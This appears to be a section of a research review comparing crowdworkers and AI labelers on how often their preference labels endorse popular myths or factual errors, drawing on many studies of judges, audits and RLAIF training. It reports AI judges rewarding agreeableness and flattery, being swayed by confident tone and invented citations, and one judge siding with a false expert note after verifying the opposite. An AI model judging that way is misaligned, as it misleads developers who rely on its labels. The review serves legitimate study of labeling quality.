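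Twelve models judged 75 of these pairs, using a rubric that put critical reasoning above agreeableness. The best five, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the annotators on 93% to 96% of pairs. Three models scored between 0% and 16%, largely because they did not reply with a single letter as instructed. Most of the best models' errors concerned ethics and relationships, and none were on the 22 pairs about beliefs and abstract ideas. That is encouraging for myths, but a model with a true error rate above 10% could still get all 22 right. Unlike the 2023 falsehoods, the flattering answers had not been selected over thousands of others.

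More instructions did not reliably help. When Pandey and colleagues gave each model an extra warning about the kinds of mistake it had made, Gemma 2 27B's score fell from 93% to 61% and GPT-4o's stayed the same. Adding a warning about false assumptions to a labeling prompt could likewise fail to help or make the labels less accurate.

The values in an AI judge's prompt can also lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with judges whose rubrics either emphasized or played down each value. Emphasizing a value raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points on average, while values drawn at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The average increase is modest for values chosen as likely to encourage agreement, and far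 smaller than the differences between the reward models above.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) describes the later experiment most like the 2023 one. A language model explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question neutrally, then defended a false answer with confidence and emotion. The same model then judged which answer was correct and rated its confidence. The experiment used five small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and all five sometimes chose the falsehood. The main measure weights each verdict by the judge's confidence, so a confident mistake counts for more than a hesitant one.

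The correction and the falsehood had the same word limit, which reduced the advantage that long falsehoods had over bare corrections in 2023. Confident mistakes were least common when the limit was 90 to 120 words, possibly because shorter answers left too little room for evidence and longer ones left more room for rhetoric.

The judges did comparatively well on the questions that TruthfulQA classes as misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. Most of them also did better on the questions that Lin and colleagues had filtered to be hard for GPT-3 than on the unfiltered ones. Both results fit the idea that the refutations of famous myths are also well known. One of the weakest categories was mix-ups between names, though it had few questions. In one, the judge had to name a historic Spanish football club that plays in white and black. The correct answer was Real Unión, and the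 persuasive falsehood was Real Madrid. Choosing Real Madrid would be the kind of error that Abdallah and colleagues studied, in which a model picks the more famous name. A crowdworker who knows Spanish football might well avoid it.

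## Fact-checking accuracy of crowdworkers and AI labelers

Most false statements in ordinary training data are wrong dates, names or figures in long answers that are otherwise good, so they are harder to notice than a whole paragraph defending a myth. To measure how well labelers catch them, researchers can take two accurate answers to the same question, change a few facts in one, and count how often each labeler picks the unchanged answer. The researchers know which answer they changed, so they already have the answer key.

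Labelers may already believe a common myth, but they rarely have a prior belief about the fact changed by an inserted error. Few people have an opinion on how many storeys the Leaning Tower of Pisa has, so a labeler who doesn't know has to guess, and will be right half the time. Someone who believes that people use only 10% of their brains will reject the correction nearly every time. Inserted errors therefore test knowledge and care, and a labeler can do well on them while still believing popular myths.

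### Wrong details in long answers

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write two answers of roughly five or eight sentences to each of 100 questions. They then changed one to three facts in one answer by hand, tried to keep the style the same, and corrected any obvious mistakes in the other. In their example about the Leaning Tower, the altered answer gives it nine storeys and the other gives eight.

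Three people judged every pair. The paper describes them only as non-experts and does not specify whether they could look anything up. They called 18% of the comparisons a tie and picked the unaltered answer in 76.8% of the rest.

| Labeler | Picked the unaltered answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt, with web search | 81% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt, with web search | 80% |
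| People, leaving out ties | 76.8% |

Leaving out ties overstates the people's accuracy, since these were presumably the pairs they found hardest. If they had flipped a coin for each tie, they would have been right about 72% of the time. But a developer can buy more than one human label. If three such people made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 81% of the time, as often as GPT-4o with search. The real figure would probably be lower, because some wrong details are harder for everyone to spot. Voting should still help here, though it would not correct a myth that most labelers believe.

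With only 100 pairs, each percentage could be off by eight points, so the study doesn't establish that GPT-4o with search beats people. The 18-point gain from adding search to the simple prompt is much harder to attribute to chance. But having GPT-4o write its own answer before comparing the two, as the detailed prompt does, gained 15 points without search, and adding search brought only two more. Writing an answer first presumably helps the model use relevant information from its training. If it has learned the myth as fact, this step could backfire, because the model would repeat the myth in its own answer and then judge the correction against it.

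Findeis and colleagues also built short pairs from 400 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, matching the best true answer to each question with a randomly chosen false one. The AI labelers were already so accurate on these pairs that the researchers call the set saturated, and search barely improved the results. Labelers of the same kind had missed many wrong details in long answers, but they had little trouble with short falsehoods on famous topics. Length must explain part of the difference, since a wrong year is easier to overlook in the sixth sentence of a long answer than in a single line. Familiarity probably also contributes, since models are trained on far more text about well-known myths than about the height of a particular bell tower.

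Choosing the false answers at random weakens this as a test of myths. For the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the false answer in the pair is that you digest them, which isn't the story parents tell children. People also didn't label the short pairs, so the pairs can't be used to measure how many human errors an AI labeler would remove.

### Code that looked right

The AI labelers did far worse on difficult programming problems. For each of 310 competition problems, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs until one failed, then paired it with a known solution. Without tools, the labelers preferred the working program in 26% to 42% of pairs. GPT-4o with the detailed prompt preferred it in 38%.

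Nobody asked people to judge these pairs, but a crowdworker who couldn't read code and guessed would be right half the time. Replacing that person with GPT-4o would raise the number of wrong labels from 50 to 62 per 100. Ignorance alone can't explain a score this far below 50%, so something about the wrong programs must have led the labelers to choose them. Findeis and colleagues suspect that models favor text resembling their own output, since GPT-4 had written all the failing programs and none of the working ones. When the labeler could run code, its score rose to 72%.

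A similar preference could affect labels on myths if a model wrote the answer repeating the myth and a person wrote the correction. It should matter less when models write both answers. The labelers in this experiment are also old by now, none newer than GPT-4o.

In a set of 116 arithmetic problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, two of the solutions marked correct were wrong. The labelers with tools consistently preferred the solutions that were actually right, which lowered their scores. A count of new errors would wrongly include both cases.

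### Checking claims with a search engine

The search-based labeler adapts an earlier method called SAFE, which checks a single answer, to the comparison of two. It works in five steps:

1. A language model decides whether a web search is likely to help with the answers. If not, the ordinary labeler judges the pair.
2. The model splits each answer into separate claims.
3. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "The final design included nine stories" becomes a statement about the Leaning Tower of Pisa.
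4. It searches the web for each claim, up to three times by default, and decides whether the results support it.
5. It reads both answers again, now with a tick or a cross beside each claim, and picks the better one.

These steps matter more than access to a search engine. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o only web search and a tool for running code, its accuracy did not noticeably improve on any of the four datasets they tried. With the detailed prompt, it often stopped giving its verdict in the required format. The full procedure also requires many searches. If each answer contains 15 claims, one preference label could take 90.

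Search works well for inserted errors because hardly any website repeats them, but many websites repeat common myths, which is partly why those myths are common. In the fourth step, the model decides whether a claim is true from its search results, and no step checks whether those pages are reliable. This should rarely matter for the 10% claim, since a search for it brings up plenty of refutations. The risk is greater with a claim like the one about learning styles, which teaching websites may endorse in good faith. In Koopman and Zuccon's test, web passages made Gemini slightly less accurate even on famous myths.

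One precaution is to restrict the search. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a similar checker, used to train models on long answers, that searches only Wikipedia because this costs less and gives tighter control, though it covers fewer topics. Wikipedia corrects many popular misconceptions, so this should help with myths. But it would also inflate scores on TruthfulQA, whose answer key often cites Wikipedia, because a checker that relies on the same pages will match the key even where both are wrong.

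The second step can fail before any search. An answer that offers five exercises "to unlock the rest of your brain" may never state that people use only 10% of it. A model told to list the facts in the answer could extract the benefits of each exercise and leave out the premise. Even if it includes the premise, the final list might show one cross and five ticks, while a short answer correcting the myth might get two or three ticks. The labeler then has to give the cross more weight than the ticks, and Findeis and colleagues leave that decision to the model. They also dropped a step in SAFE that filters out irrelevant claims, so a mistake in an aside gets a cross just like a mistake in the main point.

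Finally, a labeler may find the right evidence and disregard it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that had to decide whether another model had moved a database correctly. The judge checked the database and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but then sided with a note in which a supposed expert falsely claimed that the job had failed. This was a technical task that didn't involve a myth, but an answer that attributes a myth to "leading neuroscientists" might similarly sway a labeler that has just read a refutation.

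Researchers could easily build a direct test from the same materials. They could insert common myths instead of wrong dates into long answers, then give the pairs to crowdworkers and to AI labelers with and without search.

### Confident wording and invented citations

Labelers who cannot check a fact may judge it by how it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this with Prolific crowdworkers in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). One group checked each answer for particular kinds of error, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and explaining how to do things. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so they could easily go unnoticed in a single overall score.

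The crowdworkers' judgments of factual accuracy also depended on their general impression of an answer. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer to a completely different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these misplaced answers as containing more factual errors, even though the researchers had told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

For the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made models write either cautiously or authoritatively. They carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. This bias works against careful corrections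 of myths, which tend to say that a claim "has little support", while the myths themselves are stated flatly.

A model's tone is a weak signal of whether its answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers were wrong 40% of the time. But three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a labeler who trusted every unhedged answer would accept most of the errors.

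Early AI labelers were not clearly better than crowdworkers at putting facts before style. *Style Over Substance* (2023) reports that crowdworkers gave similar ratings to answers with and without factual errors. GPT-4 caught some of the errors, yet it ranked answers with several minor errors above correct but short ones. The rating gap implies that GPT-4 would choose the flawed answer in about 65% of comparisons. It sometimes chose an answer even while pointing out major errors in it.

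*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested the effect of tone by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the facts. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 93.3% of pairs with plain wording, and in 90.3% when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one confident. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77% to 52%, close to guessing. The effect on GPT-4o was larger when it graded single answers against a reference. It accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in plain wording but only 73.7% with hedges, perhaps because it treated some hedges as a failure to answer.

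In the same study, hedging barely affected people's accuracy, which was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This doesn't contradict Hosking and colleagues, because the nine people in the 2024 study didn't need to go by tone. They had the reference answer in front of them, which crowdworkers usually don't.

Newer models resist confident wording well, even on questions about common misconceptions. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran two tests, each on 500 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA. In one, a model rewrote the false answer to sound certain and the true answer to sound doubtful. In the other, it added invented studies and institutions to the false answer only. The table shows how often AI labelers still chose the true answer.

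| AI labeler | Confident falsehood | Falsehood with invented citations | Invented citations, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Claude's 99% score may partly reflect memory of TruthfulQA's published key, since some of the key's verdicts are disputable and Claude agreed with nearly all of them. This makes the drop with citations more striking, because Claude evidently knew most of these answers, or at least the key, and still chose the falsehood in 106 of 500 pairs when the falsehood came with references.

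*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by missing knowledge from errors caused by irrelevant features such as tone or citations. It measures bias only on pairs that the judge gets right without the added feature. Yin and colleagues report no score for plain wording, so some of the smaller models' errors may come from missing knowledge, but that can't explain why Gemma did so much worse with citations than with confident wording.

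Asking Claude to review its own verdict for bias corrected only 28 of the 106 mistakes. In many reviews, it recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but concluded that its choice was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Warning Claude before the comparison corrected 62 of the mistakes. The false answer was always the one with citations, so a labeler could have scored 100% by avoiding whichever answer had them. The same warning might lead a labeler to distrust genuine references in a correction.

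Invented references, which can mislead models, also swayed human judges in an earlier experiment cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). But Yin and colleagues tested no people, so nobody knows whether crowdworkers would have done better than Claude on the same pairs. A search engine should help both kinds of labeler, since a search for an invented study would find nothing.

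### Agreement with trained coders

The best-known evidence that models label better than crowdworkers comes from text annotation, not fact-checking. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues reported that ChatGPT outperformed crowdworkers at annotating text. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model in that comparison, GPT-3.5, did not outperform trained annotators, though a later study found that GPT-4 did. Correctness was measured by agreement with human labels.

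*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) makes a broader comparison without assuming that the human labels are right. It uses tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes or contains negative campaigning. The three researchers, all PhD students, labeled 100 texts for each task, and so did 13 language models. They also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who each labeled 20 texts from one task. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

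On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed with each other most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' average alpha was only 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than the models did on both groups of tasks. This is good evidence that recent models follow written instructions about as consistently as attentive, educated people, and more consistently than typical crowdworkers.

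Agreement between the models and the coders is weak evidence about how well either can identify myths, because none of the tasks required deciding whether a claim was true. A labeler can correctly record that a speech is about taxes without knowing whether the speaker's claims about them are true. Even if the tasks had involved truth, high agreement could mean that the models' labels reflected the same myths as the coders' labels.

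Nakamura and colleagues recommend having several models label each text and sending a person the texts on which the models disagree. This works well for ambiguous texts, since the models disagreed far more on texts the researchers also disagreed on. Clearer instructions also raised the researchers' alpha on one task from 0.27 to 0.64. But like any check that relies on disagreement, the procedure would miss a myth that all the models label as true.

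## Audits of existing human and AI labels

An audit examines labels that people already use for training or testing, whereas most of the experiments so far used items that researchers built for the purpose. The auditors look for doubtful labels, often the ones that several models reject, and have experts judge them. They then trace each confirmed error to its source, such as a careless worker, a crude labeling rule or a mistake copied from an older dataset. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 human preference pairs, but they did not audit them, because they predicted which answers people chose without deciding which choices were wrong.

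### Labels for factual consistency

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better Than Reported?*, audited four datasets in which each label records whether one text is factually consistent with another. They sampled 160 items from each dataset, had GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 label them with four differently worded prompts, and averaged the results. Two of the researchers then served as experts and labeled the disputed items without seeing the original labels or the models' labels. They discussed any item on which they disagreed.

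Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong. In one case, the source text called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled inconsistent with it. The counts below are approximate because they are converted from the published percentages.

| Task (160 items each) | Models disputed the label | Label was wrong | Models were wrong |
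|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 63 | 27 | 36 |
| Chatbot replies based on a passage | 55 | 34 | 21 |
| Claims checked against Wikipedia | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| Paraphrases | 36 | 10 | 26 |

Replacing the original labels with the models' labels would have removed about 84 errors and added about 98. The models did better when they were confident, and the experts sided with them more than two-thirds of the time when they gave their label a probability above 95%. The count leaves out errors in labels the models agreed with, because the experts reviewed only disputed items and the researchers treated every undisputed label as correct.

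Many of the original labels came from annotators trained in the task. To test ordinary crowdworkers, Nahum and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk to label 400 of the items, with three workers per item. The majority labels were close to random. The workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.07. GPT-4's answers to the four prompts had a kappa of 0.71, though they were not independent because they came from the same model. The two experts' kappa on the harder, disputed items was 0.49 before discussion and 0.85 after it.

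The researchers had already rejected almost half of the workers' submissions, for example because the explanation contradicted the label. Workers who labeled more items were more accurate, but most stopped after a few. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about untrained, lightly screened workers, but it applies less to the contractors whom companies screen for preference labeling.

The crowdworkers' 1,200 accepted labels cost $572 including two small pilots, or about 48 cents each. GPT-4 labeled all 640 items with one prompt for about $4.50, or 0.7 cents per label, and PaLM 2 cost far less. GPT-4 was therefore about 70 times cheaper per label than the crowdworkers, which is below the researchers' estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for models.

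Nahum and colleagues did not count common myths, and their task was unlikely to reveal any because it tested consistency with a source text. If a source text claims that people use only 10% of their brains and a summary repeats the claim, the correct label is "consistent". A labeler who knows the claim is false and marks the summary "inconsistent" has made an error under the task's rules.

### Preference labels and item response theory

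*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) covers preference labels directly. It examines 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four of which test how well AI judges and reward models choose the better answer. Land and Bikel collected choices from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026.

Item response theory comes from research on human exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version used here, the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ matches an item's label is

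$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

The item's difficulty is $b$, and $a$ measures how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The weakest models match the label with probability $c$ and the strongest with probability $d$. For a correct label, $d$ should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with $d$ fixed at 0, and flagged the item if $d = 0$ fitted better. More able models are less likely to match the label of a flagged item, which suggests that the label is wrong.

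The method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each label and judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. Of the 200 most suspicious items, leaving out matters of taste, 95% were mislabeled. The 3% still amounts to roughly 550 doubtful items that the method did not flag.

Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and found three main causes. Some errors came from mechanical labeling rules. One benchmark always labels the answer without planted errors as better, even after shortening it to a single sentence that no longer does what the user asked. Other errors came from older datasets. In one math problem, two people each eat four apples a day for 30 days, and the inherited answer is 150 instead of 240. The remaining items had no single best answer, such as a choice between two slogans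 for an environmental charity.

One faulty label came from GPT-4's scores for two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. The higher-scoring answer listed 13 points, including a claim that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Land and Bikel point out that this reverses the actual norm. The other answer was short and accurate, and they attribute the error to GPT-4's tendency to score longer answers higher. The method flagged eight of the 45 pairs in that part of the benchmark, a much higher rate than in the neighbouring parts, where the labels did not depend on GPT-4's scores. People had also verified these labels, so human checking does not reliably catch a false sentence in a long list.

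The claim about Japan is an error but not a common myth, since few people believe that women usually lead business meetings there. Land and Bikel sort errors by cause and do not count how many involve popular beliefs. They published the flagged items, so someone could count the myths among them. That count would mostly find myths that strong models reject, and an AI labeler would remove those errors.

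Myths that the models repeat are harder to find this way. If the label and the strongest models' answers reflect the same myth, the item looks sound. Land and Bikel also set aside 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, and inspected only the 27 on which that answer contradicted the label. If the label is right but the strongest models repeat a myth, the method flags a correct label. Something similar happened with six expert-written science questions, on which weak models' answers looked like guesses while stronger models gave the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for review rather than as corrections.

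Reward models can also reproduce faulty labels. On the preference items with suspect labels, one version of Skywork-Reward-V2 matched the label 78% of the time, versus 38% for comparable reward models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, but outsiders can't check because the data are not public.

### Inconsistent annotators

Another way to audit labels is to look for annotators who contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with two public datasets. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version of it as 0.

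For a broader measure, the researchers grouped the prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, by theme. They compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful by an average of 13 points out of 100. Inconsistent annotators therefore made the ratings more lenient as well as noisier.

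PluriHarms reports that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6% of its 150 prompts, but the appendix suggests a smaller effect. In simulated panels of five, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. The 18.6% appears to combine the two counts. Removing the inconsistent annotators would then have flipped only the 17, or about 11%. Similarly, the 13 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about half as much.

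Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so the measure may make a careful annotator who notices the differences look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators with this measure would produce a better reward model.

None of the flipped labels is known to involve a common myth. The annotators rated harm, for which the dataset has no factual answer key. Consistency checks also wouldn't reveal a shared false belief, because a person who is sure that we use only 10% of our brains will choose the answer that agrees with the myth every time, even if the question is reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about people who read an instruction differently from its author but apply their reading consistently.

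Filtering for consistency can strengthen a popular myth. Suppose that 50 of 100 crowdworkers believe the 10% claim, 30 know it is false and 20 guess. The myth gets about 60% of the labels. A consistency check that removes the guessers raises its share to 62.5%. If more workers knew the facts than believed the myth, the same check would raise the share of correct labels.

### The missing count of myth errors

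No audit described here counts common myths, and random sampling would make such a count difficult. Suppose one answer accepts a common myth and the other rejects it in one of every 500 preference pairs. A sample of 640 pairs would contain about one such pair, while a dataset of 61,000 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, would contain about 122. Auditors would have to search large datasets for myths from a carefully checked list, then keep the pairs in which the two answers disagree about the myth.

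Crowdworkers and an AI labeler would then label the same pairs. Experts would have to judge every pair, including those where the two labelers agree, so that the count includes errors both labelers make.

### Crowdworkers who answer with a chatbot

Comparisons of AI labelers with crowdworkers assume that the crowdworkers' labels come from humans. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) tested this assumption in July and August 2025 with a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. Xu and Malkin recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs, and found signs that a chatbot had helped write at least one answer for 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98% on their platform, so a high approval rate gave little assurance that someone had answered without a chatbot.

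These rates come from about 50 people per platform, and the researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot. Most of the estimates Xu and Malkin list from earlier studies fall between 20% and 46%. The researchers found no sign of AI use on Prolific when they asked participants not to use it. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced chatbot use but lowered data quality.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a model had written. Their most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, neither of which proves that a model wrote the answer. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.

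Both studies measured chatbot use in written answers, not in preference labeling. Workers could use chatbots less often for preference labeling, since clicking on one of two answers takes little effort, or more often, since asking a chatbot which answer is better leaves no pasted text or telltale style. Participants in Xu and Malkin's survey did not use AI agents that can operate a browser, but such agents are now widely available and could also do the clicking.

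Crowdworkers' use of chatbots makes human and AI labelers look more alike than they are. If crowdworkers working alone mislabel 40% of myths, a chatbot mislabels 10%, and 30% of the workers copy the chatbot, the measured human error rate is 31%. Replacing the workers with that chatbot then seems to lower the error rate by 21 percentage points instead of 30. Copying also hides new errors, because when the chatbot accepts a myth that people would have rejected, the copied labels make it look as if people accept it too. Xu and Malkin's figure for Mechanical Turk suggests that more than half of the workers could be copying, in which case the majority label is usually the chatbot's.

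Labels collected before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 largely avoid this problem, but they are older evidence of what people believe. For new labels, researchers could watch a small group of crowdworkers and compare their choices with those of workers who weren't watched.

### Agreement that reflects a shared bias

Two labelers can agree for a bad reason even if neither copies the other. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) presents a quality-control method for labels that is designed for this case. In one of its examples, a labeler prefers the longer of two answers and two reviewers approve the choice. The choice may be right, or all three may favor length. Ordinary methods count each approval as new evidence that the label is correct.

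JABER keeps a table of probabilities for every combination of two unknowns, whether the current label is correct and whether a shared bias is at work. For a single bias, the probability that a reviewer approves the label is

$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pm w+\Delta)}}.$$

The sign before $w$ is plus if the label is correct and minus if it is wrong, so a larger $w$ means a more discerning reviewer. The shift $\Delta$ is zero when the bias is absent and positive when the bias favors the current label. The method updates the whole table after each review.

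In an invented example, suppose that $w=1$, the bias adds 3, the label has a 50% chance of being correct, and the bias has a 50% chance of being present. A method that ignores the bias would give the label an 88% chance of being correct after two approvals and over 99% after five. With the joint table, the probability is only 64% after two approvals and 68% after five, because reviewers who share the bias would approve a wrong label 88% of the time. If the bias added exactly 2, reviewers with the bias would approve a wrong label as often as reviewers without it would approve a correct one, so those two cases could not be distinguished by any number of reviews.

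The system therefore has to decide when another review is worth paying for. It can accept the label, ask for another review, obtain a new label, send the item to a more reliable arbitrator or leave it unresolved. JABER considers the possible results of each step and picks the step with the lowest expected loss, including the loss from accepting a wrong label. A new label can help when another review would not, if the person or model producing it is less exposed to the bias.

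In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, JABER's expected loss was on average 4.65% lower than that of a method that tracked correctness and bias separately. In a test with real models on FEVER, a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, JABER made no labeling errors and cost 2.67% less than that method. Both gains are modest. Yang and colleagues did not count common myths either.

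Applying JABER to myths would take extra work because the method needs a visible cue for each bias, such as the length of an answer, its position or the model that wrote it. A myth has no such cue unless somebody has put it on a list, in which case a developer could give the labeler the correct information instead. For an unlisted myth with no other cue, $\Delta$ is zero, and the method counts ten reviewers who believe the myth as ten independent pieces of evidence for it.

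## Training comparisons of human and AI feedback

A wrong label does harm only if a model learns from it. The cleanest test would train two copies of one model on the same pairs of answers, one with crowdworkers' labels and the other with an AI labeler's, and then count the myths each copy repeats. Of the closest studies, one changed only the labels but measured which answers people liked, and another measured truthfulness but compared datasets that differ in much more than who labeled them.

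### Equal win rates for human and AI labels

The best-known study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023), changed only the labels. The researchers took datasets in which people had already chosen between two answers and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. The model judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to offset any preference for the first or second answer. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

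On summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model to the starting model in 71% of comparisons and the RLHF model to the starting model in 73%. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two directly, they preferred RLAIF to RLHF in 50% of comparisons on summaries and 52% on dialogue, and neither result differs significantly from a tie. On prompts about harmful topics, they rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the starting model.

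These tasks hardly involve myths. A faithful summary of a Reddit post repeats what the post claims, true or not. Helpful dialogue gives a model more chances to repeat a myth, but few conversations depend on one. Suppose one in 500 does, and that the RLAIF model always corrects the myth, the RLHF model always repeats it, and the two are otherwise equally good. Evaluators who know the facts would give RLAIF a win rate of 50.1%. Evaluators who believe the myths would give it 49.9%, wrongly favoring the RLHF model. A study of this kind could not detect either difference from 50%.

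Lee and colleagues also chose their labeling prompts by how well the resulting labels matched people's choices. When a question involves a popular myth, this method favors the popular answer.

The original work on constitutional AI offers even less evidence about myths. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare their trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that AI labels made a model less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Their main results include no truthfulness score. They considered honesty only in an earlier step, which tested whether language models could pick the better answer in 438 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. Almost half of these were new questions, mostly about subtle harms. A truthfulness score for the trained models would not have shown much about AI labelers, because people had supplied all the helpfulness labels.

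### TruthfulQA scores after training on different labels

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct measurement in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used direct preference optimization to train copies of one open model, Tülu 2 13B, on 14 preference datasets. Each copy then answered TruthfulQA's questions, and two trained classifiers judged whether the answers were both true and informative.

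Two of the datasets come from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulated human feedback with AI models to make research cheaper. One has human labels and the other has GPT-4 labels. The last three rows of the table show results for samples of equal size.

| Preference data | Labeler | Pairs | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 0 | 56.6% |
| *AlpacaFarm*, human version | People | 9,686 | 56.1% |
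| *AlpacaFarm*, AI version | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 57.7% |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | People | 60,908 | 60.0% |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 68.1% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3% |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions of AlpacaFarm, which differ by 1.6 points, or about 13 questions. Chance could easily produce that gap, and the AI version also has twice as many labels. The model probably learned little about particular myths from either set. If the choice in one pair out of 500 depends on a myth, the human version contains only about 19 such pairs.

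The nine-point gap between UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions, but it is weak evidence about labelers because the two sets contain different prompts and answers. UltraFeedback includes prompts from FalseQA, a collection of questions with false premises. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model on only the 2,339 pairs with FalseQA prompts, its TruthfulQA score rose to 60.8%, about as high as with 60,908 human-labeled pairs from Anthropic. They had removed TruthfulQA's own questions from the full UltraFeedback set, so the model wasn't trained on the test questions.

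The researchers also made three subsets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with answers from strong, middling and weak models, which led to scores of 58.9%, 60.6% and 60.5%. They conclude that GPT-4's choices between answers mattered more than the quality of the answers. This suggests that labels can affect truthfulness, but GPT-4 labeled all three subsets, so the comparison doesn't show that people would have chosen worse.

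The questions labelers are asked may also explain part of the gap. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated several qualities separately, including truthfulness. Training on the average of these ratings gave 69.3%, compared with 67.6% for GPT-4's single overall score. People also rated qualities separately in HelpSteer, and training on that set raised the score by almost four points with fewer than 10,000 pairs. Asking crowdworkers about truth separately, as Coyne proposes, might therefore reduce GPT-4's apparent advantage in the table.

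The training algorithm also changed the results. With a reward model and reinforcement learning instead of direct preference optimization, UltraFeedback's score rose to 71.5%, while Nectar's fell to 60.1% and Anthropic's to 58.0%. GPT-4's labels therefore gave UltraFeedback a large advantage over Anthropic's human-labeled data but gave Nectar almost none.

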